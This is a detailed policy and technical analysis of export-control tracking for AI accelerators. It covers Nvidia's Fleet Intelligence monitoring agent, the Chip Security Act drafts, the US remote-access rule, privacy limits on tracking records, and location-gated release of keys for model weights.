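Nvidia and the US government have acted before any such trial. A Commerce Department rule on remote users of AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its monitoring software. By 9 December, Congress was close to passing a law on tracking exported chips.

An operator abroad will mostly face these demands from its supplier, Nvidia, and from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports. Nvidia wants its software on the servers and access to the building for occasional checks. It can stop selling to a customer it doubts, as it did with Megaspeed in 2025. BIS can refuse licences and seek penalties. Under the tracking law, it could accept inspections, company statements or network signals as evidence that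 chips have stayed out of China. Under the remote-access rule, it also needs to know who uses the chips, which no location check can show.

### Fleet Intelligence, from option to obligation

Nvidia first described its monitoring service in December 2025 as optional for customers. It presented the service as a way to keep GPUs running by spotting power surges, overheating and failing parts early, and did not mention smuggling in the announcement. Nvidia later released the service generally as Fleet Intelligence, after trials with customers including the neoclouds Lambda and IREN.

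The service depends on a software agent that the operator installs on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects readings from the server, its GPUs, the NVLink connections between them and the network. The readings include power use, temperature, how busy each GPU is, memory errors, and driver and firmware versions. The agent can't change any settings. Nvidia publishes its source code, and an operator can save a sample of the output to see what the agent sends.

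Operators see the results on a web portal, for all their sites or by "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location. They can receive alerts by email, set their own threshold for flagging a GPU as suspiciously idle, and download reports on inventory, power use, downtime and the daily integrity check.

A compute zone is a label attached at enrolment, presumably by the operator, and on its own it is no better evidence of location than an entry in the operator's inventory. The software that Nvidia demonstrated privately in 2025 measured network delays to Nvidia's own servers, which are much harder to fake. Nvidia's public descriptions of Fleet Intelligence don't explain whether it estimates location from those delays, the server's network address or only the label. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible,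 Report Says* (2026) adds only that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's closed interview with House investigators, Nvidia required non-US neoclouds to use the service. Nvidia said the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, which suggests the operator, not Nvidia, has to present the proof. Nvidia also reported that the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but did not break the number down by country. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, so the service still covers only a small part of the trade.

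In the paragraph that introduces the requirement, Nvidia didn't give a start date or mention machines it has already sold. The omission of those machines matters most for the H100 and other Hopper GPUs, which Fleet Intelligence monitors without attestation. Nvidia also didn't define "neocloud" there or explain what it will do when a server stops reporting. The requirement might not apply to a shell company that claims to be buying servers for its own use, and the alleged smuggling schemes relied on roughly that kind of company.

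Nvidia will also continue its post-shipment verifications, visiting customers' sites to check that products are still where they are allowed to be. These visits can cover servers in boxes, which the agent cannot check. An inspector can catch dummy servers by comparing the accelerators' identifiers with those on the dashboard, so an operator should have a current list of identifiers by slot ready for each visit.

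### Which chips and which proof the Chip Security Act covers

Nvidia's requirement applies to some of its own customers. The Chip Security Act would apply to exported data-centre accelerators from any designer, including AMD. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025. The original *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export, and left the method to the department.

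Later drafts are more detailed and mostly more lenient. Huizenga (2026) offered the fullest recent one, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, in June 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It defines the covered products by export-control class: 3A090 for high-performance chips, 4A090 for computers built with them, and 5A002.z for encryption products that reach similar performance. It excludes ordinary processors, most network switch chips, and anything that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. The 2025 bill had no such exclusions and could have covered the most powerful gaming cards. The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States.

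The amendment lists four kinds of acceptable proof, which it calls chip security mechanisms:

- **Audits:** periodic inspections or inventories at the site that the US government approved.
- **Company attestations:** periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for. These are statements by a company, unlike the signed reports that a GPU produces.
- **Ping-based checks:** secure software that exchanges timed messages with a trusted landmark server.
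- **Other methods:** anything else, alone or in combination, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern.

The Commerce Department, not the operator, chooses among these methods, and it may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept statements from a large American cloud company in Germany but require ping-based checks from a little-known neocloud in Malaysia.

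Company attestations are the cheapest option, but few foreign operators could use them. The attesting company must be headquartered in the United States, be a subsidiary of such a company, or persuade the Commerce Department that it is reliable. An American company must also certify that it has continuous and secure control over the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American customer that only rents computing power from a Malaysian operator would probably not qualify, because it doesn't control repairs or disposal.

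The 2025 bill required a mechanism that verified a chip's location, but the later versions require one that can show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. In the June amendment, that means a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Commerce Department names. Delay measurement can meet the newer standard more easily because it doesn't have to distinguish Johor from Singapore.

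The amendment would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or physical changes to hardware, but it would not forbid Commerce from doing so. Without that direction, Commerce would likely start with software, audits and paperwork. Its requirements would have to use techniques that are feasible on the day the law takes effect, so better methods would have to wait for a later review.

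### How the deadlines and the duty to report have changed

A marked-up draft of the *Chip Security Act* dated 15 July 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extends the deadline from 180 days to one year and adds the list of acceptable mechanisms. Trade groups asked Congress for a feasibility review in the same month. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, suspects that industry pressure caused the delay, which is plausible but unproven. Rehman claims no legal expertise but quotes several clauses of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The table compares that version with the drafts before and after it.

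| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must show | Where the chip is | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Same |
| How far Commerce must go | Whatever is feasible | As far as practicable | As far as its own recommendations support |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
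| Who must report, and when | A licence holder with credible information about diversion or tampering | Whoever the regulations name, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Same trigger, but Commerce may omit the duty |
| Review of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Adopting stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

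For operators, the most important change is to the reporting trigger. Under the 2025 bill, a server that went silent would not have required a report, because silence is not credible information about diversion. Under the 2026 versions, silence could be enough, because a mechanism that gets no reply can't confirm anything. Regulations would first have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This would stop smugglers from avoiding a report by taking a server offline, but honest operators could also have to report power cuts and long repairs. However, the June amendment changed the reporting duty from one the regulations must include to one they "may include", so Commerce could drop it.

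The amendment also lets Commerce check who owns an exported chip and where it is, and keep a record of every covered chip's location and user. Commerce could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in the chip's design, sale, distribution or physical security, which might include a data-centre landlord. The 2025 bill applied only to holders of a licence or other export authorisation. Rehman objects that the record is optional, which is a good objection because one seller's record may no longer show who has the chip after several resales.

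The budget for all this is small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee version would require ten more employees at BIS and cost $12 million up to 2031. The new employees would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. Ten people could not also visit many data centres, so BIS would have to rely largely on evidence from chip makers, cloud companies and outside auditors. The budget office also expects BIS to deny more export licences under the law.

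In return, operators might get easier access to chips. The June amendment requires Commerce to recommend ways to relax export controls for countries when the products have security mechanisms. It only requires recommendations, so a buyer can't plan a purchase around them. Commerce can also waive the amendment's requirements if they would unduly burden US competitiveness, other conditions are met, and Congress gets 30 days' notice.

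If the president signed a law on 31 December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce would have to report its planned mechanisms by 29 July 2027, propose regulations by 27 September and issue the final ones by 31 December 2027. Its first review of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and requiring them could take two more years. As Rehman points out, improvements might arrive four years after the law.

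### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, argued in its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military.

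Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), senators were planning by mid-July to include it in their version of the defence bill. The House passed an earlier version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The narrow margin doesn't show how much support chip tracking has, because most Democrats voted against the defence bill over the war in Iran, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026).

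House Republicans released the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Rogers, 2026) on 8 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days. On 9 December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) confirmed that the tracking requirements come from the Chip Security Act, one of three export-control bills in the package.

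On that date the House had not yet voted on the December text, so the tracking requirements were not law. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the package contains a softened version of another bill, on chipmaking equipment. Negotiators may also have changed the tracking provisions from those in the June amendment. An operator should check the enacted section before relying on any date or duty in the table.

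### When the server stays but the user is elsewhere

A location check can't detect a Chinese company that rents servers in Johor over the internet. Chinese AI developers have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres this way without importing them.

The Commerce Department's remote-access rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Whether a server needs a licence can therefore change with the data centre's customers, even if the server stays in the same rack. The rule is "interim final", which means that it is already in force but the department may still revise it.

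The evidence for this rule is mostly commercial. An accelerator can prove its identity, and telemetry can show how busy it is, but neither shows who is paying for the work or benefiting from it. An operator needs to know who ultimately owns each customer, how many accelerators the customer uses and for how long, and whether it lets anyone else use them. The operator should also add together the usage of customers with the same owner, because ten subsidiaries renting 50 accelerators each can give their parent company as much computing power as one customer renting 500.

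A determined customer can hide behind a front company, just as a smuggler can, and ownership checks are slower and more open to judgment than a timed reply. Chinese developers also have a strong reason to look for operators that do little checking, because they have a lot to lose. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely.

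NVIDIA announced in November that it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide. It also supports legislation to give the rules explicit authority, which suggests that their current legal basis may be open to challenge. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would make Commerce require licences for remote access, which would give the policy a firmer legal basis.

### Other governments

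No other government appears to require regular proof of location as the Chip Security Act does. The closest measure is probably Malaysia's, which its trade ministry announced in July 2025. It requires a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia or move them through the country, but does not require operators to prove that chips staying in Malaysia are still in place.

Singapore has relied on ordinary criminal law. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about who would receive the machines. Tracking requirements are meant to expose this kind of deception, which prosecutors can punish only after someone discovers it.

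### An operator in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has 150 training servers in a building in Johor. One hundred contain a total of 800 H100s, bought in 2024, and the other 50 contain 400 B200s, bought in 2026. The company has ordered 25 more B200 servers for delivery in February 2028. The table shows how each demand would apply, assuming the Chip Security Act becomes law on 31 December 2026 with the terms of the June amendment.

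| Hardware | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 H100s, installed | Agent and readings, without attestation; coverage of older machines unconfirmed | Probably no mechanism until the company sells or moves them | Counts towards computing power supplied to Chinese companies |
| 400 B200s, installed | Agent, with daily attestation | Probably no mechanism until the company sells or moves them | Same |
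| 200 B200s, due in 2028 | Agent, with daily attestation | Mechanism chosen by Commerce | Same |

The company starts with Nvidia's requirement because Nvidia could enforce it at any time. The company installs the agent on all 150 servers without waiting to learn whether the requirement covers the older ones. Two thirds of its accelerators are H100s, so it runs its own attestation on those and files the results.

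A company's dashboard might show 1,192 accelerators instead of 1,200 because an H100 server containing the other eight is being repaired in Kuala Lumpur. The company can document the repair with a signed removal permit and the repairer's confirmation of the serial numbers. Nvidia can then accept the explanation or send someone to check it. Without those records, the company would have trouble showing that the server had not been diverted.

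The Chip Security Act would affect the company mainly through new deliveries. Its requirement would apply when somebody exports a chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user or use within a country. The 200 accelerators that arrive in 2028 would need a mechanism. The 1,200 already installed would seem not to need one for now, although Commerce could still ask where they are.

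The company would like to provide a written statement once a year, but Commerce requires ping-based checks because the company has no American parent and Commerce has not recognised it as reliable. A landmark in Singapore gets signed replies from the new accelerators in 4 ms, too fast for them to be in mainland China. If the regulations include a duty to report, sending a new server for repair could trigger it after a grace period. The company would then send BIS the same permit and serial numbers that it would show Nvidia.

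The remote-access rule causes more difficulty. In March 2027, a start-up registered in Singapore asks to rent 480 accelerators, 40% of the 1,200 then installed. Over 30 days that would be 345,600 accelerator-hours, worth about $690,000 at $2 an hour. The start-up's parent is an AI developer in Hangzhou. The company checks its existing customers and finds two more subsidiaries of the same parent, each renting 60 accelerators. The new contract would bring the group's total to 600, half of the company's capacity.

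Every accelerator would remain in Johor and pass every location check. The company still delays the contract until it confirms how the rule defines significant computing power and whether it needs a licence. It should also ask about the 120 accelerators that the group already uses. If it goes ahead, it needs a contract that forbids the start-up from subletting, and logs that show which customer had each accelerator each hour.

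In 2028 the company decides to sell ten of its H100 servers to a buyer in Thailand. It needs a Malaysian permit for the shipment and may also need a US licence. The servers' 80 accelerators would now need a security mechanism too, because they are moving from one foreign country to another. The company should find out which proof Commerce will accept for H100s before it signs the sale.

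## Limiting what tracking reveals about people and companies

To satisfy Nvidia and BIS, the Malaysian operator would hand over repair permits, accelerator identifiers and perhaps customer logs. These records also contain information about the technician who did the repair, the tenants (customers who rent the servers) and the operator's own business. Unlike the location of a laptop, which an employee carries, a server's position in a rack reveals almost nothing about any employee. The privacy problems therefore come mainly from the other records that tracking produces.

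### Staff

Tracking hardware movements creates records about staff. Door logs, barcode scans, camera footage and removal permits together show which technician was in which hall, when, and for how long. An employer that collects these records to catch thieves could easily start using them to rank technicians by speed or count their breaks. The records can also mislead. A door log for 02:14 on a Sunday shows whose badge opened the door. That is a reason to check the camera footage, but it does not prove who took the server.

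Tracking a training workstation kept at a developer's home raises much the same privacy problem as tracking a laptop. Wi-Fi positioning would in practice reveal the developer's home address, and restarts and bursts of activity may show when the developer is there. The employer already has the address in its payroll records, but neither the people watching a security dashboard nor the chip's manufacturer needs it. Until the machine goes missing, it is enough for the tracking system to report that it is "at the authorised user's home".

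### Tenants and operators

Telemetry, the readings a machine sends about itself, reveals more about tenants than location does. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the Fleet Intelligence agent collects. The most revealing readings are each GPU's energy use, memory use and NVLink traffic, and how much of the time its tensor cores (the circuits that do most of a model's arithmetic) are busy. Nvidia notes that the energy totals can help show which "workloads or tenants" consume the most power. Separate readings for different kinds of arithmetic could also help distinguish a company running a compressed model from one training a new model.

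Suppose 60 servers containing 480 H100s rise to nearly full power in the same minute, then run for 40 days, dipping together every few hours as if saving a checkpoint. An observer could reasonably infer a single training run. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second assumed earlier for each H100, the run used about 6.6 × 10²³ operations. That is enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.6 trillion tokens, or a smaller model on more text. The observer can't tell which, because the readings don't include the text or the weights. But the size of the run and the day it ended would still be useful to a competitor.

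The names in the collected data can reveal more than the readings. The agent sends each server's hostname, and engineers often name servers after the project, as in "protein-train-03". The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* also describe a tool that analyses raw system messages about GPU faults. These messages can include the name of the program that was running.

A tenant that runs the agent itself can choose whether its cloud provider sees the readings. According to Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*, the tenant's administrator has to invite the provider, and the invitation covers the tenant's whole organisation. A neocloud that installs the agent on its own servers, as Nvidia now requires outside the United States, presumably doesn't need an invitation. Its tenants should ask what data it collects and who else can see that data.

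Operators want to keep secret how much hardware they have and how busy that hardware is. A rival or lender who learned that accelerators were idle could infer that business was slow. The address of a large data centre is seldom secret, since anyone can find it in satellite photographs. An attacker is more likely to lack details about what is inside the building, and Fleet Intelligence gathers many of them in one place, including network addresses, drive serial numbers and software versions. It also checks servers against Nvidia's database of known security flaws. The owner needs the results to fix the flaws, but an attacker who stole them could use them to find vulnerable servers. Governments have the same worry about machines that do military or intelligence work.

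The owner's inventory may be even more dangerous, because it records which drives have held model weights. That information belongs in a separate list that very few people can open.

### Rules on monitoring staff

NIST's advice on privacy is brief. Under the note to PE-20, as reproduced on the website myctrl.tools, agencies consult their general counsel and senior privacy official about location technologies. The note in the same site's *CM-8(8) Automated Location Tracking* is weaker, with agencies told only that they "can" coordinate with privacy officials if tracking affects individuals. Neither note limits what data an organisation may collect or how long it may keep the data.

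The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which UK law still largely follows, limits how information about any identifiable living person can be used. It covers a repair record that includes a technician's badge number, but not an accelerator's serial number. The employer must have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, collect only the data needed for it, and delete the data when it is no longer needed. The employer also needs a legal ground, which is usually its legitimate interest in protecting its property. Consent is rarely a valid ground because an employee can't freely refuse.

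If monitoring is likely to create a high risk for people, the employer must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. The assessment describes the monitoring, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out how the employer will reduce the risks. EU regulators list nine signs of high risk, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. Tracking technicians through a data hall would normally involve two, because the monitoring is systematic and employees have little power to object. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement as well.

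*Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, by the Article 29 Working Party (then the joint body of EU data protection regulators), discusses software that locates company mobile devices. It suggests that the system can record a device's position but show it to the employer only if somebody reports the device lost. This would suit home workstations well. In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office tells employers to use the least intrusive method available and to remember that people expect more privacy at home than at work.

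None of this prevents a company from tracking its accelerators, but it affects how long the company keeps the records. A company that counts its spares once a year would have to keep camera footage for about 13 months to cover every theft. That would be hard to justify when it could count them every month and keep 45 days of footage. More frequent counts take more staff time but reveal thefts sooner.

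In Australia, New South Wales's Workplace Surveillance Act 2005 generally requires employers to give employees 14 days' written notice before starting surveillance. An employer that tracks an employee through a vehicle or other object must also put a clearly visible notice on that vehicle or object. The Act defines a tracking device by its primary purpose, so the definition could cover a satellite tracker but probably not a server's health-monitoring agent.

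This is a problem for the second tracker hidden deep in a crate. If the company's own driver carries the crate, the tracker may also track the driver, but a thief who saw a notice would know to search for the tracker. The company would need a magistrate's authority to track the driver secretly, and it can get that authority only to investigate suspected unlawful activity at work. A company that ships hardware within the state should get legal advice before hiding a tracker.

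### The case against a tracking channel

Data protection law covers individuals, so it does little for an operator worried about its own security. Critics of the Chip Security Act argue that any channel built to report a chip's location gives attackers a new target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, made this argument against the 2025 versions of the bill. Manufacturers sell the same chips to American and allied governments, armies and hospitals, so an attacker who found a flaw in the channel might use it to locate or disrupt those customers' chips. The flaw could remain in old chips for years.

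The group's warning about disruption depends partly on a provision in the Senate version that told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. The group wrote that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, but the provision called only for a study. The fear that one requirement will lead to another is more reasonable. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* mentions technology policy experts who expect location tracking to raise privacy concerns among customers and eventually bring more intrusive controls.

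Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* took a similar position in August 2025, arguing that a built-in control creates a single point of failure and would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer, wrote it, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder, and rejected only controls fixed in the hardware.

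Both Nvidia and the policy group cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to decrypt messages. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users encrypt messages the government couldn't read. The chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the data the government needed was attached to a message. There are only 65,536 possible checksums, so a user could keep trying false data until some passed. The policy group wrongly says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore better evidence that users can defeat a government control than that criminals will take it over, and it is as much a reason to worry about spoofed locations as about backdoors.

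### China's summons

Nvidia's statement came days after the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over its H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The US government had recently said it would allow H20 sales to China again. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents.

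The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely (TRT World, 2025). It relied on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The regulator did not present a technical test of an H20, and a proposal in Congress to add a feature doesn't show that the feature already exists.

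The suspicion has some basis, though. US agents have reportedly hidden trackers in server shipments, and within five months of the summons Nvidia was demonstrating location software. Neither Nvidia nor a foreign buyer can easily prove that a chip has no hidden function. China also has an interest in discouraging checks that would expose smuggling, and in moving its companies to domestic chips.

Chinese objections to US controls go well beyond tracking. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rules in November 2026. The ministry objected to interference in trade, so a more private location check would not have addressed its complaint.

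### What the agent sends

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say that checking a chip's rough location needs no new hardware and reveals very little. CAIS Action Fund argues that the owner would control the software, which would use the same secure channels as attestation and could not change the chip's performance or read its computations. The group adds that operators already collect power readings that reveal more about their work than a location would. Its *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* stresses that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are.

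Fleet Intelligence supports the claim about hardware, since it runs on GPUs that customers already own, and Nvidia has extended it to older ones such as the A100. Tom's Hardware points out that the agent is read-only, so Nvidia couldn't use it to switch off a GPU it found in China. The policy group also predicted extra components, higher power use and slower chips, but the software normally uses under 1% of processor capacity and less than 500 megabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's *Usage*.

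A bare location check reveals little, but Fleet Intelligence reveals more. Its agent sends dozens of fields, and none of those listed is a set of coordinates. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the service judges location from telemetry and communication delays. The agent also sends readings that aren't needed to check which country a GPU is in, such as how busy its tensor cores are. An operator may be happy to share those readings in return for early warning of a failing part, but that purpose is separate from checking location.

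Neoclouds outside the United States can no longer refuse that arrangement, although Nvidia originally described the data as managed by the customer. The software still isn't a hardware backdoor, and a single command stops it from reporting. That command protects smugglers as much as honest owners, so a reporting requirement has to treat a failure to report as suspicious.

The June 2026 amendment would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of each chip's location and user, which weakens CAIS Action Fund's assurance that location data would stay with companies.

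The agent's design avoids some obvious security mistakes. By default, the agent accepts commands only from inside the server, and it sends data out over an encrypted connection. In a location check, the server could similarly open the connection and the landmark could then send its random number through it, so the owner wouldn't have to open the firewall to outside requests.

The agent's present code is read-only, but operators following Nvidia's instructions run it with administrator rights, so a malicious update could do more than read data. The release notes for an earlier version list several security fixes, including tighter access to the agent's files. Such fixes are routine, but they show that monitoring software has flaws too. Operators should test each update on a few servers and let the agent connect only to the addresses it needs.

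The policy group is therefore right that a tracking channel adds risk. If the channel is a small, separate program that sends signed timing replies, the risk is probably modest and worth accepting for exported accelerators. A control built permanently into the chip, or a single database of every chip's exact position, is much harder to justify.

### Revealing less, and what it costs

The simplest improvement is to answer only whether a chip is inside its approved area. An export authority that wants to keep chips out of China doesn't need to know which building in Johor they are in. The approved area has to stay fixed, because a checker who could draw a new one each time, and got answers derived from the chip's exact position, could halve the possible region with each question. Twenty questions would narrow Malaysia's roughly 330,000 square kilometres to about a third of a square kilometre.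 A yes-or-no answer won't show a server leaving its hall for somewhere else in the country, so the owner still needs its own precise records.

Some reports need a place name, but a broad one is often enough. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says that a compute zone can be a data centre, a state or a country. The operator can enter the label when it enrols a server, so it could enter just "Malaysia". This currently hides little, because Nvidia's agent also sends the server's public network address, which often identifies the city or the company.

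Independent landmark operators could limit what the manufacturer learns. An operator would time the replies, check the signatures, and give the manufacturer only a signed yes or no. The operator would still see the network address. Sending the replies through a relay would hide the address but add delay, which weakens the evidence of location. Somebody would also have to pay the operator and audit it, and a court could order it to hand over any data it keeps. It should therefore keep the timings only briefly after each check, long enough for someone to investigate a faulty landmark.

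Deleting old data takes little effort but makes it harder to investigate problems discovered late. Nvidia's *Settings* gives a default retention period of 365 days, which the operator can change. A server that reports once a minute produces 525,600 sets of readings in that time, compared with 43,200 over 30 days. Maintenance staff may want a longer history, but only for a few temperatures and error counts. US export rules generally require companies to keep transaction records for five years, so an operator may need to keep the results of location checks long after it deletes the readings used to produce them.

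Operators can easily keep staff names out of device records. A record can show that technician T-18 changed a part, while a different department keeps the list that links codes to names. The coded record is still personal data under the GDPR, and colleagues may guess who T-18 is if only one person works on Sunday nights. Looking up a name takes time in an emergency, so someone with access to the list has to be on call. Nvidia's dashboard has a label for a "point of contact" (formerly "people in charge"). A shared address for the operations desk works better there than a person's name, and it stays correct when that person leaves.

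Published source code lets outsiders check what the agent does. The listing on pkg.go.dev, for example, shows a component that sends data to a central service for "long-term storage". But somebody has to read the code, and the operator has to confirm that the installed program was built from it. The agent's code also doesn't cover the GPU's firmware or show what Nvidia does with the data it receives. Most operators can run a quicker test by using the agent's offline mode for five minutes, which writes its data to local files. Staff can then check those files for project names and anything else they didn't expect to send.

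### One log entry, before and after

Suppose a technician at the Johor neocloud replaces a network card in one of its B200 servers on 9 March 2027. The server restarts at 02:31 and resumes work for a drug company. A careless operator might put everything it knows into one entry and give Nvidia access to all of it. The table compares that entry with a reduced version in which an independent landmark operator does the timing.

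| Detail | Full entry | Sent to Nvidia | Kept by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:31:07 on 9 March | 9 March | Exact time, for 90 days |
| Server | "protein-train-03" | Nothing | Asset number |
| Accelerators | Eight identifiers | Eight identifiers and signed results | Same |
| Position | Coordinates, hall 2, rack 7, public network address | "Inside the approved area: yes" | Hall and rack |
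| Activity | 9.4 kilowatts; tensor cores 71% busy | Nothing | Readings, for 30 days |
| Tenant | Name of the drug company | Nothing | Name, in a separate customer log |
| Repair | Technician's name and badge number | Nothing | "Network card replaced by T-18" |
| Retention | 365 days for everything | Five years for the answer | As shown in each row |

The reduced entry still contains all eight identifiers, because Nvidia can't match the signatures to its sales records without them. Nvidia learns little from the identifiers, since it made the chips and usually knows who bought them. The operator also has to keep the customer log, which it needs for the remote-access rule.

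Nvidia's current agent can't produce this entry. Its instructions describe an option to switch off individual components, but it is unclear whether a neocloud could use that option and still meet the 2026 requirement. Operators with enough buying power should ask for a location check that runs without the rest of the telemetry.

Suppose the server stops reporting on 30 March. Nvidia can see that it was in the approved area the day before, but not in which building, so it has to ask the operator. The operator finds the rack in its inventory and sees that T-18 was the last person to open the server. Two managers unlock the list of names and phone the technician, who took the server to Kuala Lumpur for repair that morning and forgot to file the permit. With the full entry, Nvidia could have found the technician's name and called directly. Using the reduced entry took perhaps half an hour longer,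 but it kept the technician's and the drug company's names out of Nvidia's records for the other three weeks.

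## Tying access to weights to location, and responding to an alarm

The Johor operator found its missing server with one phone call. If a thief had taken the server, the operator would have known it was gone, but the thief would still have had the drives. An alarm doesn't make a drive unreadable, and a wipe command can't reach a drive that the thief has put in an offline computer, so the protection has to be in place before the server moves.

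One way to tie access to location is to make the server need regular messages to keep reading the weights, so that it loses access when they stop. This is the reverse of a remote wipe, which works only if the server receives a message.

### Releasing a key only in the right place

The design works in this order:

1. The owner encrypts the weights before writing them to any drive. Each site's copy has its own key, so cancelling one key doesn't affect the other copies.
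2. The owner holds the keys in a key service, a separate system in another locked room or building. A thief who takes a whole rack gets encrypted drives and no key.
3. When a server starts, it creates a temporary pair of keys inside its protected environment, a part of the hardware that the operating system can't read. It sends the public key to the key service with its attestation report.
4. The key service compares the report with the inventory, to confirm that these are the enrolled parts running approved software.
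5. The key service checks separate evidence that the server is in its approved place.
6. If both checks pass, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only that server's protected environment can unlock it.
7. The permission lasts for, say, one hour. The server repeats the checks every ten minutes, and each pass restarts the hour. If the hour runs out, software in the protected environment erases the key and the weights.

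Most of this is available commercially. Microsoft's cloud, for example, can release a key only to a machine that passes attestation. The location check in step 5 is unusual. The RAND study by Nevo and colleagues doesn't include it. Neither does *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending models against the most capable states. The draft does have accelerators prove their identity and firmware before they receive sensitive data.

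The evidence an owner can use to locate a server depends on who controls the building. Network delay is too coarse to distinguish a data hall from its car park, so an owner with its own hall would use the switch port and the rack's door sensor. The port number has to come from the switch, because a stolen server could report any port. For a server rented abroad, a signed timing reply can at least confirm the country.

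Checking location helps most when attestation fails. Someone who extracts keys from a server, as *TEE.fail* did, may be able to make a different computer pass attestation from anywhere. If access also depends on location, that computer must connect through the right port in the right hall. This prevents an attacker from using it elsewhere, but doesn't stop one working inside the hall.

Even with expiry, the owner can't recall a key that somebody has copied, only refuse to release it again. Encrypting the remaining copies with a new key doesn't protect the stolen drive, which the old key still opens. The protected environment also has to time the hour itself, because whoever holds the server can change its clock. Current hardware only partly meets these needs. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to store its keys where the rest of the server can't reach them, and they point out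 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the ordinary processor's protected environment to isolate memory.

The design also protects only the copies of the weights that it covers. According to *Security*, a May 2025 talk by a co-leader of the group behind the draft standard, AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. Servers can also write weights to disk in crash reports when they fail, so the owner has to stop them from saving their memory this way or encrypt what they save.

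### When a check fails by mistake

While a model is running, its weights are in memory in readable form, and refusing to renew the key doesn't remove them. Unplugging the server does, so deliberately erasing memory is mainly useful when a server has failed a check but is still running. The failure may be due to an attack or a loose cable.

Erasing memory by mistake can be expensive. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, or $20,000 an hour in total, and halts if one server drops out. The team saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, so a sudden stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, and restarting takes another 20. Each mistake then costs about $12,000. The company can tolerate that once a month, but if every accelerator has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, the run will stop about ten times a day and lose nearly six hours.

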